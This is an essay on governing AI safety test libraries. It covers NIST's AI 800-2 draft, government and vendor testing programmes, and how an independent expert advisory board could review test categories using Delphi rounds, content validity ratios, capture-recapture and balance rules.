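A government could set minimum rules for how organisations run benchmarks. The closest US document to such rules is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have followed, as *Between Rigor and Reality*, a November 2026 study of how safety benchmark developers understand the use and maintenance of their benchmarks, still cites the draft.

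The NIST AI 800-2 draft is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations at AI developers, companies that deploy AI and third parties. It affects people who maintain benchmarks only indirectly. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, goes through the draft's practices in order. Under the draft, evaluators should first define what they want to learn and select a benchmark that fits. They should then design a test protocol, track results and look for bugs. Finally, they should report statistical uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims.

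Under this scheme, the evaluator is mainly responsible for dealing with gaps in a benchmark. If a library has no privacy category, an evaluator who cares about privacy should choose a different library or add another test. That is reasonable for a specialist who can read the list of categories and knows what is missing, but it does little for a customer who sees only a final score. None of the practices discussed in the Princeton comment deals with who owns a benchmark, who funds it or who may veto a category.

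A maintainer can still work out what would make such evaluations possible. Evaluators who must track results over time need version numbers, those who must report uncertainty need scores for individual questions, and those who must look for bugs need a way to get wrong answers fixed. The Princeton researchers saw the effect of such mistakes when they studied 14 AI models in over 500 benchmark runs. τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, contained grading errors that penalised some agents for correct work, so agents that were rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately.

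The draft's suggestion to release transcripts, the full record of what a system received and did, conflicts with keeping tests hidden. The draft calls releasing them an emerging practice, while the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a requirement for judging the safety of agents. Their case is supported by the transcripts from τ-bench, in which incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, a pattern that the final scores did not reveal. But a transcript from AILuminate's official test would contain the secret prompt. A maintainer could release transcripts only for retired prompts, or show them to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential.

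NIST does not plan to publish the comments it received, though they may be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare AI companies' requests with the final text. Some groups have published their own submissions, so there will be a public record of their requests even if the final version leaves them out. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, joined 17 other civil society groups in asking NIST to make civil rights an explicit requirement and to encourage benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending.

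International guidance leaves a similar gap. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, states that it does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations. It also excludes adversarial testing, which includes much of what a safety test library does.

NIST has moved on to other projects. Its AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, seeks comments on a different draft until 22 February. "Uplift" is the help an AI model gives people beyond what they already know.

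The US government is also involved in testing models. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes AITE, a July 2026 program that separates the people who supply tests from the developers whose models take them. Data providers submit original datasets and tasks in their own fields, and NIST tells them how leading models perform. Model providers submit their models and learn how they compare with others. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST holds the data in a closed environment. If the models run inside it, the questions never reach a developer's servers, which would solve the problem that AILuminate and ARC-AGI share.

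AITE relies on volunteer data providers, so its coverage will depend on who finds it worthwhile to take part. A hospital group or a software company can gain from seeing which model does best on its own work. Nobody gains commercially from submitting a test about harassment, so such a topic might go untested unless NIST commissioned a dataset.

The government has also worked with a commercial vendor, Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale developed under an agreement with CAISSI. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025, so it has commercial ties to firms whose models it tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, stresses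 that the questions are new to the models and that the data is held out. This addresses leaks to developers in general, but Scale itself still has the questions.

### The six questions side by side

The table gives the main answers for the five test programmes and for NIST's guidance, which contains no tests.

| Arrangement | Who owns the tests | Who pays | Who chooses the categories | Who sees the hidden set | Who can change or retire tests | Who hears complaints |
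|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Sponsors, including companies | An open working group, by consensus | MLCommons and suppliers; providers receive prompts during tests | MLCommons and its working group | A contact person and feedback channel at MLCommons |
| ARC-AGI | ARC Prize Foundation | Donors and sponsors | The foundation, following Chollet's idea of intelligence | The foundation; companies receive the semi-private puzzles | The foundation | The foundation |
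| FrontierMath | OpenAI owns the 300 questions it commissioned | OpenAI | Epoch AI and its mathematicians | Epoch; OpenAI, except for the holdout solutions | Epoch | Epoch |
| VERA-MH | Spring Health | Spring Health | Spring Health, with clinicians and academics | Developed in the open | Spring Health; the council's power is unclear | Spring Health; the council's role is unclear |
| AITE | Data providers supply them and NIST holds them | US government, for the infrastructure | Data providers propose tasks in NIST's programme | NIST and each task's provider | NIST, presumably | NIST |
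| AI 800-2 draft | No tests | US government | Evaluators, when they select a benchmark | No hidden set | NIST can revise the guidance | NIST, by email during the comment period |

Nonprofit ownership does not by itself determine who can see a benchmark's hidden material. Epoch and MLCommons are both nonprofits, yet an AI developer saw most of FrontierMath's answers, while AILuminate's sponsors have no comparable right to see its hidden prompts. The difference came from the contract terms. A commercial vendor could adopt the stricter terms without changing its legal form, for instance by denying funders access to hidden probes and naming its funders on the day of release.

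Complaint handling is harder to fix by contract. In all five test programmes, complaints go to the organisation that runs the tests, and only VERA-MH has an outside body that might hear them. The organisation then has to judge its own mistakes, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam when FutureHouse challenged its answers. FutureHouse could back its complaint with a published audit, but a suicide prevention charity that thought a probe rewarded dangerous advice would probably have to send an email, with no guarantee of a reply.

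## How an advisory board reviews test categories

A charity that objects to a probe needs someone who has to consider the objection and a deadline for an answer. An advisory board that reviews the library on a fixed timetable can provide both. No vendor seems to have published a review cycle, so the one described here combines methods that psychologists, medical researchers and risk analysts use for similar decisions.

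### From the vendor's file to its written reply

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical library left privacy off its base list, leaving 11 categories, and the library's board has ten outside experts. The cycle starts when the vendor sends them a file on each category. Each file contains the category's definition, the vendor's reasons for including it, a sample of its probes, the failure rates of recent systems, and how often the judge model agrees with human graders. Members need to see the probes as well as the category's name because two tests of the same risk can give opposite results, as with AgentDojo and InjecAgent.

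Each member then privately rates every category as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The ratings are private because a junior member who hears a famous professor call a category essential may not want to disagree.

The form also needs a "cannot judge" option. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including risks to the welfare of AI systems. The severity scale covered harm to people and institutions, so the experts had to adapt its column on human and civil rights to rate AI welfare. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question, not a view of how much the risk mattered. A board would misread such ratings if it counted them as votes against a category.

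Next, members nominate risks they think the vendor has missed. Three of the ten might have privacy in mind, but one writes "leaks of customer records", another "helping a stalker find an address" and the third "guessing someone's illness from their questions". The board's secretary has to decide whether to count these as one risk or three.

The members then discuss the nominations and the categories they disagreed on. They can see the first-round votes, but not who cast them. Some disputes end as soon as the vendor clarifies a definition. Everyone then rates the categories again in private, on a form that now includes privacy as a category. The board publishes its recommendation with the votes. By an agreed date, the vendor replies to each point in writing and states what it will change, in which version, and why it rejects the rest. The board can insist on a change only if its founding terms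 give it that power.

Reviewing 11 files at 30 minutes each takes a board member five and a half hours before any discussion. Members have other jobs, so one or two full cycles a year is probably the limit. The board would need a shorter procedure for a new kind of attack that appears between cycles.

### Counting the votes

The three-way rating comes from the American psychologist Charles Lawshe, who in 1975 proposed a way to check whether the questions in a hiring test matched the demands of the job. His content validity ratio (CVR) counts only the "essential" votes:

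CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of reviewers, and n is the number who call the category essential. The ratio is 1 if every reviewer calls it essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. On a board of ten, nine "essential" votes give (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8, and eight give 0.6.

Lawshe compared such results with chance. If ten members voted by tossing coins, a category would get at least nine "essential" votes 1.1% of the time and at least eight 5.5% of the time. The usual standard accepts a result only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so nine votes are enough and eight are slightly too few. The same ratio is weaker evidence from a small board than from a large one.

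| Board size | "Essential" votes | CVR | Chance of at least that many from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 18.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.6 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.8 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

Many expert panels use a fixed percentage instead, and the exact wording of the rule can decide a close case. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a reporting guideline for studies of academic publishing, had experts rate each proposed item from 1 to 9 and accepted it if 80% of the ratings were 7 or higher. Eight supporters out of ten would meet that threshold but not the one in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), whose panel kept a best practice only if agreement was above 80%. Other panels accept 75%. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists some health recommendations that experts adopted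 at 75% and others that they adopted at 80%.

These thresholds are conventions, so a board should choose one before anybody votes. Otherwise a vendor that wants to drop a category that received eight votes can argue for a threshold that excludes it.

The more categories a board votes on, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by luck. If every member voted by coin toss on a form with 11 categories, there would be an 11% chance that at least one category got nine or more votes. If eight votes were enough to pass, the chance would be 46%.

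Beating coin tosses is a low bar, because real members rarely vote at random. Suppose each member is agreeable and calls 80% of the vendor's proposals essential without reading the file. A category would then get at least nine of the ten votes 38% of the time. The ratio also measures agreement rather than correctness, so ten members who learned the same mistaken view from the same textbooks would produce a perfect ratio of 1.

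Members can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. A 2023 survey found broad consensus among experts on how AI laboratories should make their systems safer. *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* summarises two reviews of that survey. Both reviewers rated it highly but raised concerns about who had answered, how the researchers had chosen the statements, and how far abstract agreement would carry over into practice. Ten board members might all call "privacy" essential even though five are thinking of hacked databases and five of stalkers. This is another reason to put sample probes in the file.

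A board would need outside evidence to find out whether its members were right. It could record its votes and check a year later whether the harms people had reported fell into the categories it had called essential. This check would be rough because incident reports miss a lot, but it could at least expose a clear mistake, such as unanimously dismissing a category whose harms were later widely reported in the news.

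### Risks that nobody listed

Even a perfect set of votes does not show what is missing from the library. If all ten members in the example rated all 11 categories as essential, every category would have a CVR of 1, but the library would still have no probes about privacy.

Adding more raters does not fill gaps in the list of risks they rate. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, which came from an earlier review that had sorted most of the 1,725 risks in 74 existing frameworks into 24 groups. That review was broad, but a danger absent from all 74 frameworks would have had no line of its own on the form, however many experts filled it in. Open nomination addresses this problem directly, though the board still does not know how many risks its members also failed to think of.

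Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. Software engineers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many faults inspectors missed in a program.

A board could split into two groups and have each write its own list of risks before opening the vendor's files. Say that one group lists 12 risks and the other lists 10, with 8 in common. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14. The second group found 8 of the first group's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the risks that exist, its 10 are two thirds of the total:

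estimated total = (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

By this estimate, about one risk is missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that the groups search independently, so the second group is no more likely to spot a risk the first group spotted than any other. Experts with the same training break this assumption. Suppose there are 30 risks. Half come up in textbooks and conference talks, and the other half are familiar only to teenagers, carers or people who have been stalked. Two groups of security researchers would both draw on the textbook half. Their lists would overlap heavily, the estimate would be near 15, and the board would conclude that its list was almost complete when half the risks were still missing.

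A second group with a different background is better. Suppose the board asks some youth workers and victims' advocates for a list, and they name 10 risks, only 4 of which are among the 14 already found. The estimate rises to 14 × 10 / 4 = 35. This figure could be too high, since groups with different specialisms tend to overlap less than they would by chance. But the board has also gained six new risks, which are more useful to it than the estimate.

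The estimate also depends on how the secretary matches the entries. If only 6 of the 8 apparent matches between the first two lists are the same risk, the groups have found 16 risks and the estimate becomes 20. Matching can be difficult even with careful definitions. Saeri and colleagues keep "weapons & cyberattacks" separate from "dangerous capabilities", but acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. A board should therefore keep looking for risks if the estimate is high, and should never publish a low estimate as proof that its list is complete.

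### Rating twice

The practice of rating in private, seeing the group's answers and rating again comes from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, described in 1963. In their experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires and feedback, they ranged from 167 to 360, but there was no way to check whether they had become more accurate.

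Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds and give two reasons for using the method. Anonymous ratings reduce the influence of status and pressure to conform, and exchanging reasons lets experts learn from one another. Further rounds can also clear up apparent disagreements by letting people who misread a definition correct their ratings. On a test library's board, a member who thought "privacy" covered only hacked databases might change their vote after reading a colleague's note about stalkers.

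Panels differ in which items they vote on a second time. In the GLOBAL study, an item that reached the threshold in the first round was final, and the second round, an in-person meeting, dealt only with the rest. This saves time, but the items everybody accepted at first sight get the least discussion, and a shared mistake is most likely to be among them. A board could reopen a settled category whenever one member gives a written reason.

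Members also drop out of long procedures. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* began with a panel of 60 experts and ran six rounds, with participation between 46% and 70%. If the panel stayed at 60, about 28 people took part in the smallest round. Agreement on the best practices for each problem ended above 90%, partly because the panel had dropped every practice with agreement of 80% or less. Experts who disagreed may also have been more likely to stop answering. A board that reports rising agreement should therefore also report how many members voted in each round and which categories it removed.

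Some researchers would replace the human panel with artificial experts. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *PSI-Delphi*, use such a panel to decide how much weight each factor should get when no data can settle the matter. Artificial experts are easier to keep available than human ones, but they are a poor choice for finding risks missing from the library, because language models learn from much the same text and probably overlook many of the same ones. Khan and Prithula warn that shared assumptions can distort a result if nobody tests them.

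The most relevant Delphi project for AI testing is Evals-consensus, which the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) announced as an initiative to build agreement on how to evaluate AI systems. It takes input from people in government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice, and anyone can volunteer through its website. The organisers preregistered the protocol, so the procedure was publicly fixed in advance. Preregistration would also suit an advisory board, since it stops anyone from picking a threshold after seeing the votes.

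The project's starting material seems to come from a systematic review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which lists Evals Consensus among its authors' affiliations. The review collected existing evaluation practices, with two reviewers at each step, and a Delphi study that was still running in June was already using its findings. The reviewers caution that relying on highly cited work may under-represent newer or marginal views. This could repeat the missing category problem, because if experts mainly rate practices from well-known papers, their consensus will lean towards what those papers cover.

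Evals-consensus has apparently not published any results yet, and it covers how people should run and report evaluations, not which risks a library should include. A vendor could borrow its procedure but would still have to choose the categories itself. The vendor would also be recruiting from a small field. David Manheim, whom Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* introduces as Evals-consensus's head of methodology, co-wrote the study by Saeri and colleagues, as did Sean McGregor, who led BenchRisk. Many of the study's co-authors also served on its panel. Two groups recruited from these circles would probably produce similar lists.

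### How far expert reviewers agree

BenchRisk, the framework that gave AILuminate its top rating, also offers a rare measurement of how well expert reviewers agree. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) had five of the framework's authors separately judge whether BBQ, a test of social bias in language models, had adopted each of 196 possible safeguards. The raters were unanimous on 117, split four to one on 33, and split three to two on 46.

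Two of these raters, picked at random, would agree on about 79% of the items. That sounds high, but some agreement comes from luck, and more of it when one answer is much commoner than the other. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. McGregor and colleagues report 0.53, which they call moderate. Working backwards from the votes, that corresponds to chance agreement of about 56%, so κ = (0.792 − 0.557)/(1 − 0.557) = 0.53. The raters achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

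These conditions favoured agreement, because the raters had helped build the framework and most of the items were factual questions about published documents. Advisory board members would come from different fields and would answer a vaguer question, whether a category is essential. But the five raters did not confer, and McGregor and colleagues attributed many of the disagreements to simple errors, which a discussion could have caught. For BenchRisk's published scores, two reviewers discussed their differences until they agreed. The test also covered only one benchmark, so 0.53 is a rough guide to the agreement a board should expect before its members talk.

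The same votes can produce a high content validity ratio (CVR) and a low kappa. Suppose each of the 11 categories gets nine votes out of ten, and the dissenting member varies. Each category has a CVR of 0.8, which looks excellent, but kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than chance, because the members do not agree on which categories deserve the dissenting votes. The board has approved everything, so its votes do not help the vendor decide what to cut if money runs short. A low kappa is not necessarily a fault, since a board with 11 good categories may have no reason to separate them. But if all the board's votes look like this year after year, the members are probably not reading the files.

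Disagreement is deeper over what counts as harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, which draws on interviews from November 2025 to January 2026, an academic who had built a mental health benchmark said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. His team needed training sessions, large group discussions and several rounds of annotation to reach acceptable agreement, and he found the meetings extremely hard to schedule. One developer's experience cannot show how common this is, but it suggests that hiring clinicians will not by itself give a vendor a clear line between safe and unsafe answers.

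### Consensus or a record of disagreement

The developers in *Between Rigor and Reality* disagreed about how to treat disagreement between raters. One, with more than ten years in the field, saw it as a defect to fix, because if two qualified people grade the same answer differently, the score depends on who graded it and the test cannot be measuring safety well. Another argued that safety is partly subjective. The stereotypes that matter in a Western country may differ from those that matter elsewhere, so she wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views instead of enforcing a single correct one.

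When members disagree because a definition is vague, the board should fix the definition and vote again. When they disagree about a fact, such as how often chatbots reveal home addresses, they should look for evidence. But members may also have read the same studies and weighed the risks differently. For example, a psychiatrist might think that a chatbot should discuss suicide openly with a distressed user, while a colleague thinks it should only give a helpline number. More training might get them to give the same grade, but then the vendor wouldn't know that its experts were divided.

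Consensus rules also affect which probes stay in a library. *Between Rigor and Reality* cites a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found disclosed uncertainty about how to label items in 94% of them. Many handled it by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. This makes the remaining scores more consistent, but it also removes cases such as a user asking how many painkillers are safe to take at once, who might have a headache or be planning an overdose. Developers most need to know how their systems behave in these cases. A library could keep them in a separate group, report the full spread of expert grades for each answer, and leave them out of the main score.

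On a mixed board, majority voting can reject a category that every member qualified to judge it wants to keep. Suppose two of the ten members are psychiatrists who call a category on eating disorders essential, while the other eight, who know little about the subject, call it useful. The CVR is −0.6, and the category fails. Some of the eight might abstain if the form includes a "cannot judge" option, but people do not always recognize when they know too little to judge. The board could let two members with relevant expertise keep a category in the library for one more cycle if they explain their reasons in writing.

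There is another reason to set a lower threshold for keeping a category than for removing one. An unnecessary category uses some of the vendor's probes and computing time, but when a category is missing, the people it would have protected may never learn that nobody ran the test. The risk is that the base list grows every year, so each minority category should expire on a set date unless new evidence or new votes support it.

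Public bodies and industry groups already acknowledge unsettled questions in AI evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends that evaluators draw on a range of expertise where scientists do not yet agree on a risk, and that they openly discuss the pros and cons of key design choices. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute about a meeting of government AI institutes, presents both areas of agreement and open questions.

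The equivalent for a library's board is a recommendation that gives the vote on each category and the main reasons on each side. An average alone can hide important differences. In the ratings that Saeri and colleagues collected, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (the race between developers or states) had the same mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, although the margins of error overlap. Similarly, a five-to-five vote on a test category might mean that all the members were unsure, or that the five clinicians disagreed with the five engineers. Publishing votes by profession would show which, but it would also reveal how a board's only child psychiatrist voted. The board can avoid this by publishing the reasons without the professions and breaking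 down the vote only for larger groups.

The vendor's reply should then address the minority's reasons as well as the result. A statement that a future release may include a change, like the one about the Stanford psychiatrists' proposals for AILuminate, would not be enough. If the vendor in the example leaves privacy out despite nine votes for it, customers can at least read why before they rely on the score.

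## What makes an advisory board independent of the vendor

A vendor can follow every step of the review cycle and still get the answer it wants, because it normally sets up the board that votes. Suppose the vendor that left privacy off its base list has a board of nine, and all nine think privacy belongs there. They may keep quiet if the vendor can replace them next year. If they speak up, customers may never hear of it, because the vendor owns the minutes.

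An advisory board's independence from the vendor depends mostly on its founding terms, which specify who appoints, pays and removes members, how long they serve, what they can see, who sets the agenda, who may publish, and what the vendor must do with the advice. A vendor can still get around almost any of these terms without breaking a rule.

### Appointment, pay and removal

A vendor that picks the board's members can influence which harms the test library covers, even if the members have no ties to it. If it appoints only distinguished experts on weapons, fraud and hate speech, nobody on the board will know enough about data protection to press for a privacy category. Nominations from outside organizations, such as a medical college or a consumer group, make this harder, though the vendor may still choose which ones to ask.

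Google's 2019 AI ethics council had no protection from the company that created it. Google announced the eight members on 26 March and planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, largely because of her views on transgender rights. Another member withdrew. Google had appointed every member and could end the dispute by dissolving the council, which it did on 4 April. A board with its own procedure for replacing members might have survived the loss of one.

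A board fee of $20,000 a year matters less to a surgeon than to a youth worker who earns $60,000, for whom it equals a third of their salary. Unpaid boards are biased differently, towards people whose employers cover their time, and in this field those employers are often AI companies.

Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust. The company set up the trust in 2019 with $130 million that it cannot take back, which gives the board some independence. Meta gave the trust another $150 million in 2022, but it could have chosen not to. A vendor with a similar trust could therefore regain influence over its advisory board by waiting for the money to run low.

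Under the Oversight Board's charter, the trustees can remove members for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decided a case. A vendor bound by that rule could still decline to renew a critic's term, and with one-year terms it could do so every year. A single long, non-renewable term gives members less reason to please the vendor. Staggered terms prevent the vendor from replacing everyone at once, but if it fills three of a board's nine seats each year, it will have chosen six of the nine members after two rounds.

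### A trial with factory auditors

The best measurements of how inspection works when inspectors depend on the companies they inspect come from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to send the regulator a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system already had some of the safeguards a vendor might write into a board's terms. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

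These safeguards did not keep the auditors honest. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost around 40,000. Many auditors had probably skipped some measurements. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as only just within it. When independent engineers measured the smoke at the same plants, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

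The trial covered 473 plants for two years and moved about half of them to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

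Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. But auditors in the new system still put 39% of their smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

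Every plant in the new system was subject to all parts of the reform, so the trial cannot show which part mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could still bribe a better-paid auditor. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with repeat measurements. An auditor who was randomly assigned but paid too little could not afford to do the work.

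An expert board could copy the central fund quite easily, but random assignment needs several vendors. If five vendors each paid $180,000 a year into a fund, it could pay 45 experts $20,000 each and assign nine to each vendor at random. The fund would have to randomize within each field, or one vendor might get only engineers. It would also need multi-year contracts, so that a vendor could not leave as soon as it was assigned a strict board.

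An advisory board's judgments are harder to check by repetition than physical measurements are. Two engineers who sample the same smoke should get similar readings, but no instrument can measure whether privacy is essential. If members' fees depended on agreeing with a second panel, they would learn to guess the majority view. For example, if only two psychiatrists saw the need for a category on eating disorders, they would lose money by saying so.

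The fund could still check whether members read their files. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The fund could slip ten probes with wrong scoring rules into a member's file of 100, such as a rule that fails a travel assistant for making a permitted booking. A member who catches only two of the ten is probably not reading carefully.

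The drop in pollution also depended on the regulator's power to punish plants severely, which a library's board lacks. Gujarat's regulator had cut off electricity or water at about one in ten plants in the year before the trial. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution the most. A vendor that receives an honest but unwelcome report from its board risks only its reputation, and only if outsiders find out.

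### Access, agenda and the right to publish

Board members cannot object to what they do not see. When Meta's Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it put 46 questions to the company. Facebook refused to answer seven and only partly answered two. The unanswered questions included how the platform's design had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The board published the refusal but had to decide the case without the answers.

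A vendor can also give its board more material than members have time to review. Reading 1,200 probes at two minutes each takes 40 hours. If the files arrive a week before the vote, most members will rely on the vendor's summary. A minimum notice period would help. Letting the board's secretary draw a random sample of probes would also help, because a vendor that chooses the sample can leave out its weakest work.

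A vendor that controls its advisory board's agenda can get real advice on the wrong question. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice in 2019 not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for Taser drones to stop attacks in schools. Board members had little notice and urged the company not to go ahead. Axon paused the project within days, but nine members resigned.

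The board's public criticism clearly put pressure on Axon, but others criticised the plan too, and it is hard to say how much the resignations added. Members can resign only once, and the company may then appoint more agreeable people. A test library's vendor could bypass its board in a similar way on a smaller scale, by asking it how to word the privacy probes while preparing a release that drops half of them. The founding terms could let any three of the nine members put an item on the agenda and require the vendor to bring every change in the base categories to the board before release.

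A vendor can grant an advisory board the right to publish and still delay publication, for example by requiring a "confidentiality review" with no deadline. The advice may then come out after the version the board criticised is obsolete. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing hidden probes would ruin them. But confidentiality terms can cover much more than the tests. FrontierMath's contract, for example, kept OpenAI's funding of the benchmark secret.

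A new California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows organisations that assess AI risks to remove trade secrets and security details from the annual reports they file with the state. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full version for five years. An advisory board could adopt the same rule and give the vendor 30 days to request removals.

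### Advice that a vendor may ignore, must answer or must follow

A board's advice places no constraint on a vendor that is free to ignore it. Requiring the vendor to reply in writing is stronger, but the vendor can comply with a sentence such as "we are assessing feasibility". The founding terms could treat such a reply, or a failure to reply within 60 days, as acceptance of the advice.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025), which sets the rules for organisations that write American National Standards, offers a good model for written replies. The organisation writing a standard must reply in writing, with reasons, to anyone who objects during the comment period. If the objection remains unresolved, the organisation must also tell the objector about the appeals process, show the objection to all the voting members, and give them a chance to change their votes. The guaranteed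 appeal covers only procedure, so a privacy group could appeal because a committee never considered its objection, but not merely because the committee considered it and disagreed.

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but it had no power to reverse them.

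A library's vendor could divide authority in the same way, letting the board cast binding votes on single probes but only advise on the base categories. The vendor would then keep the important decisions. In the hypothetical library, removing one faulty probe changes the failure rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while dropping the privacy category lowers it by three percentage points.

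Giving the board binding power over everything has drawbacks too. Members who approved the privacy probes have a reason to defend them later. A part-time board that must approve every release could also delay an urgent correction. A reasonable compromise is to let the board veto the removal of a category and to require the vendor to answer the rest of its advice in writing.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on advanced AI, has an advisory panel that its chair does not hand-pick. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that accompanies the panel's procedures. The panel advises him and includes nominees from 30 countries and representatives of the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Members are supposed to work towards consensus, and the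 report can note dissenting views where they fail to reach it.

The UK government first published the notice of the panel's procedures in February 2024, three months before the interim report came out. Google's employees had no comparable rules to appeal to when they objected to a member of its council. But the panel's procedures say only that dissent "can" appear, so somebody has to decide whether it does, and a vendor could exploit that loophole. The panel has also had an easier task in one respect, because Bengio has no product to sell, while a vendor's board may have to tell the company that funds it to delay a release.

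### Balance and recusal on a board of nine

A balance rule limits how many members can come from one interest group. Under ANSI's requirements, organisations classify people by the business or other interests they represent, and must consider at least three groups: producers, users and general interest. On a library's board, the producers would include the vendor and the developers whose systems the library tests. Users would be the companies that rely on the scores, and the general interest group could include academics or patients' advocates.

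ANSI's traditional criterion for safety standards is that no single group may have more than a third of the members, which means three at most on a board of nine. For other standards, the criterion only prevents one group from having a majority, so four would be acceptable. ANSI can approve a different formula, and an organisation that does not meet the criterion has to seek more members from the missing groups. Nobody has to check whether one group dominates the process unless an interested party complains in writing.

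A vendor could meet the limit through the way it defines the groups. Three employees of AI developers, three consultants to AI developers and three people from testing companies would make three equal groups, even though all nine earn their living from the industry. ANSI prohibits groups created to avoid the balance requirement, but enforcement depends on someone noticing them. It also requires members to disclose funding that might change their classification. For example, if a nine-member board has three producers and a professor classified as general interest, reclassifying her as a producer because an AI developer funds her laboratory would give producers four seats and put the board over the limit.

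Whether three producers can block a category depends on the voting rule. ANSI gives the example of a two-thirds majority of those voting, not counting abstentions. If all nine members vote, the other six can add privacy over the producers' objections. If one of the six abstains, only five of the eight votes are in favour, which is 62.5%, and privacy fails. A vendor that wants to block it therefore needs only one of the six to abstain, perhaps because that member feels unqualified to judge.

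Lawshe's test, which compares the votes with coin tosses, gives a small group even more power. On a board of nine, at least eight members must call a category essential, because seven or more would do so by chance 9% of the time. Any two members can then keep a category such as privacy off the list. A demanding threshold therefore favours the vendor when the vendor would rather leave a category out, even though it looks rigorous.

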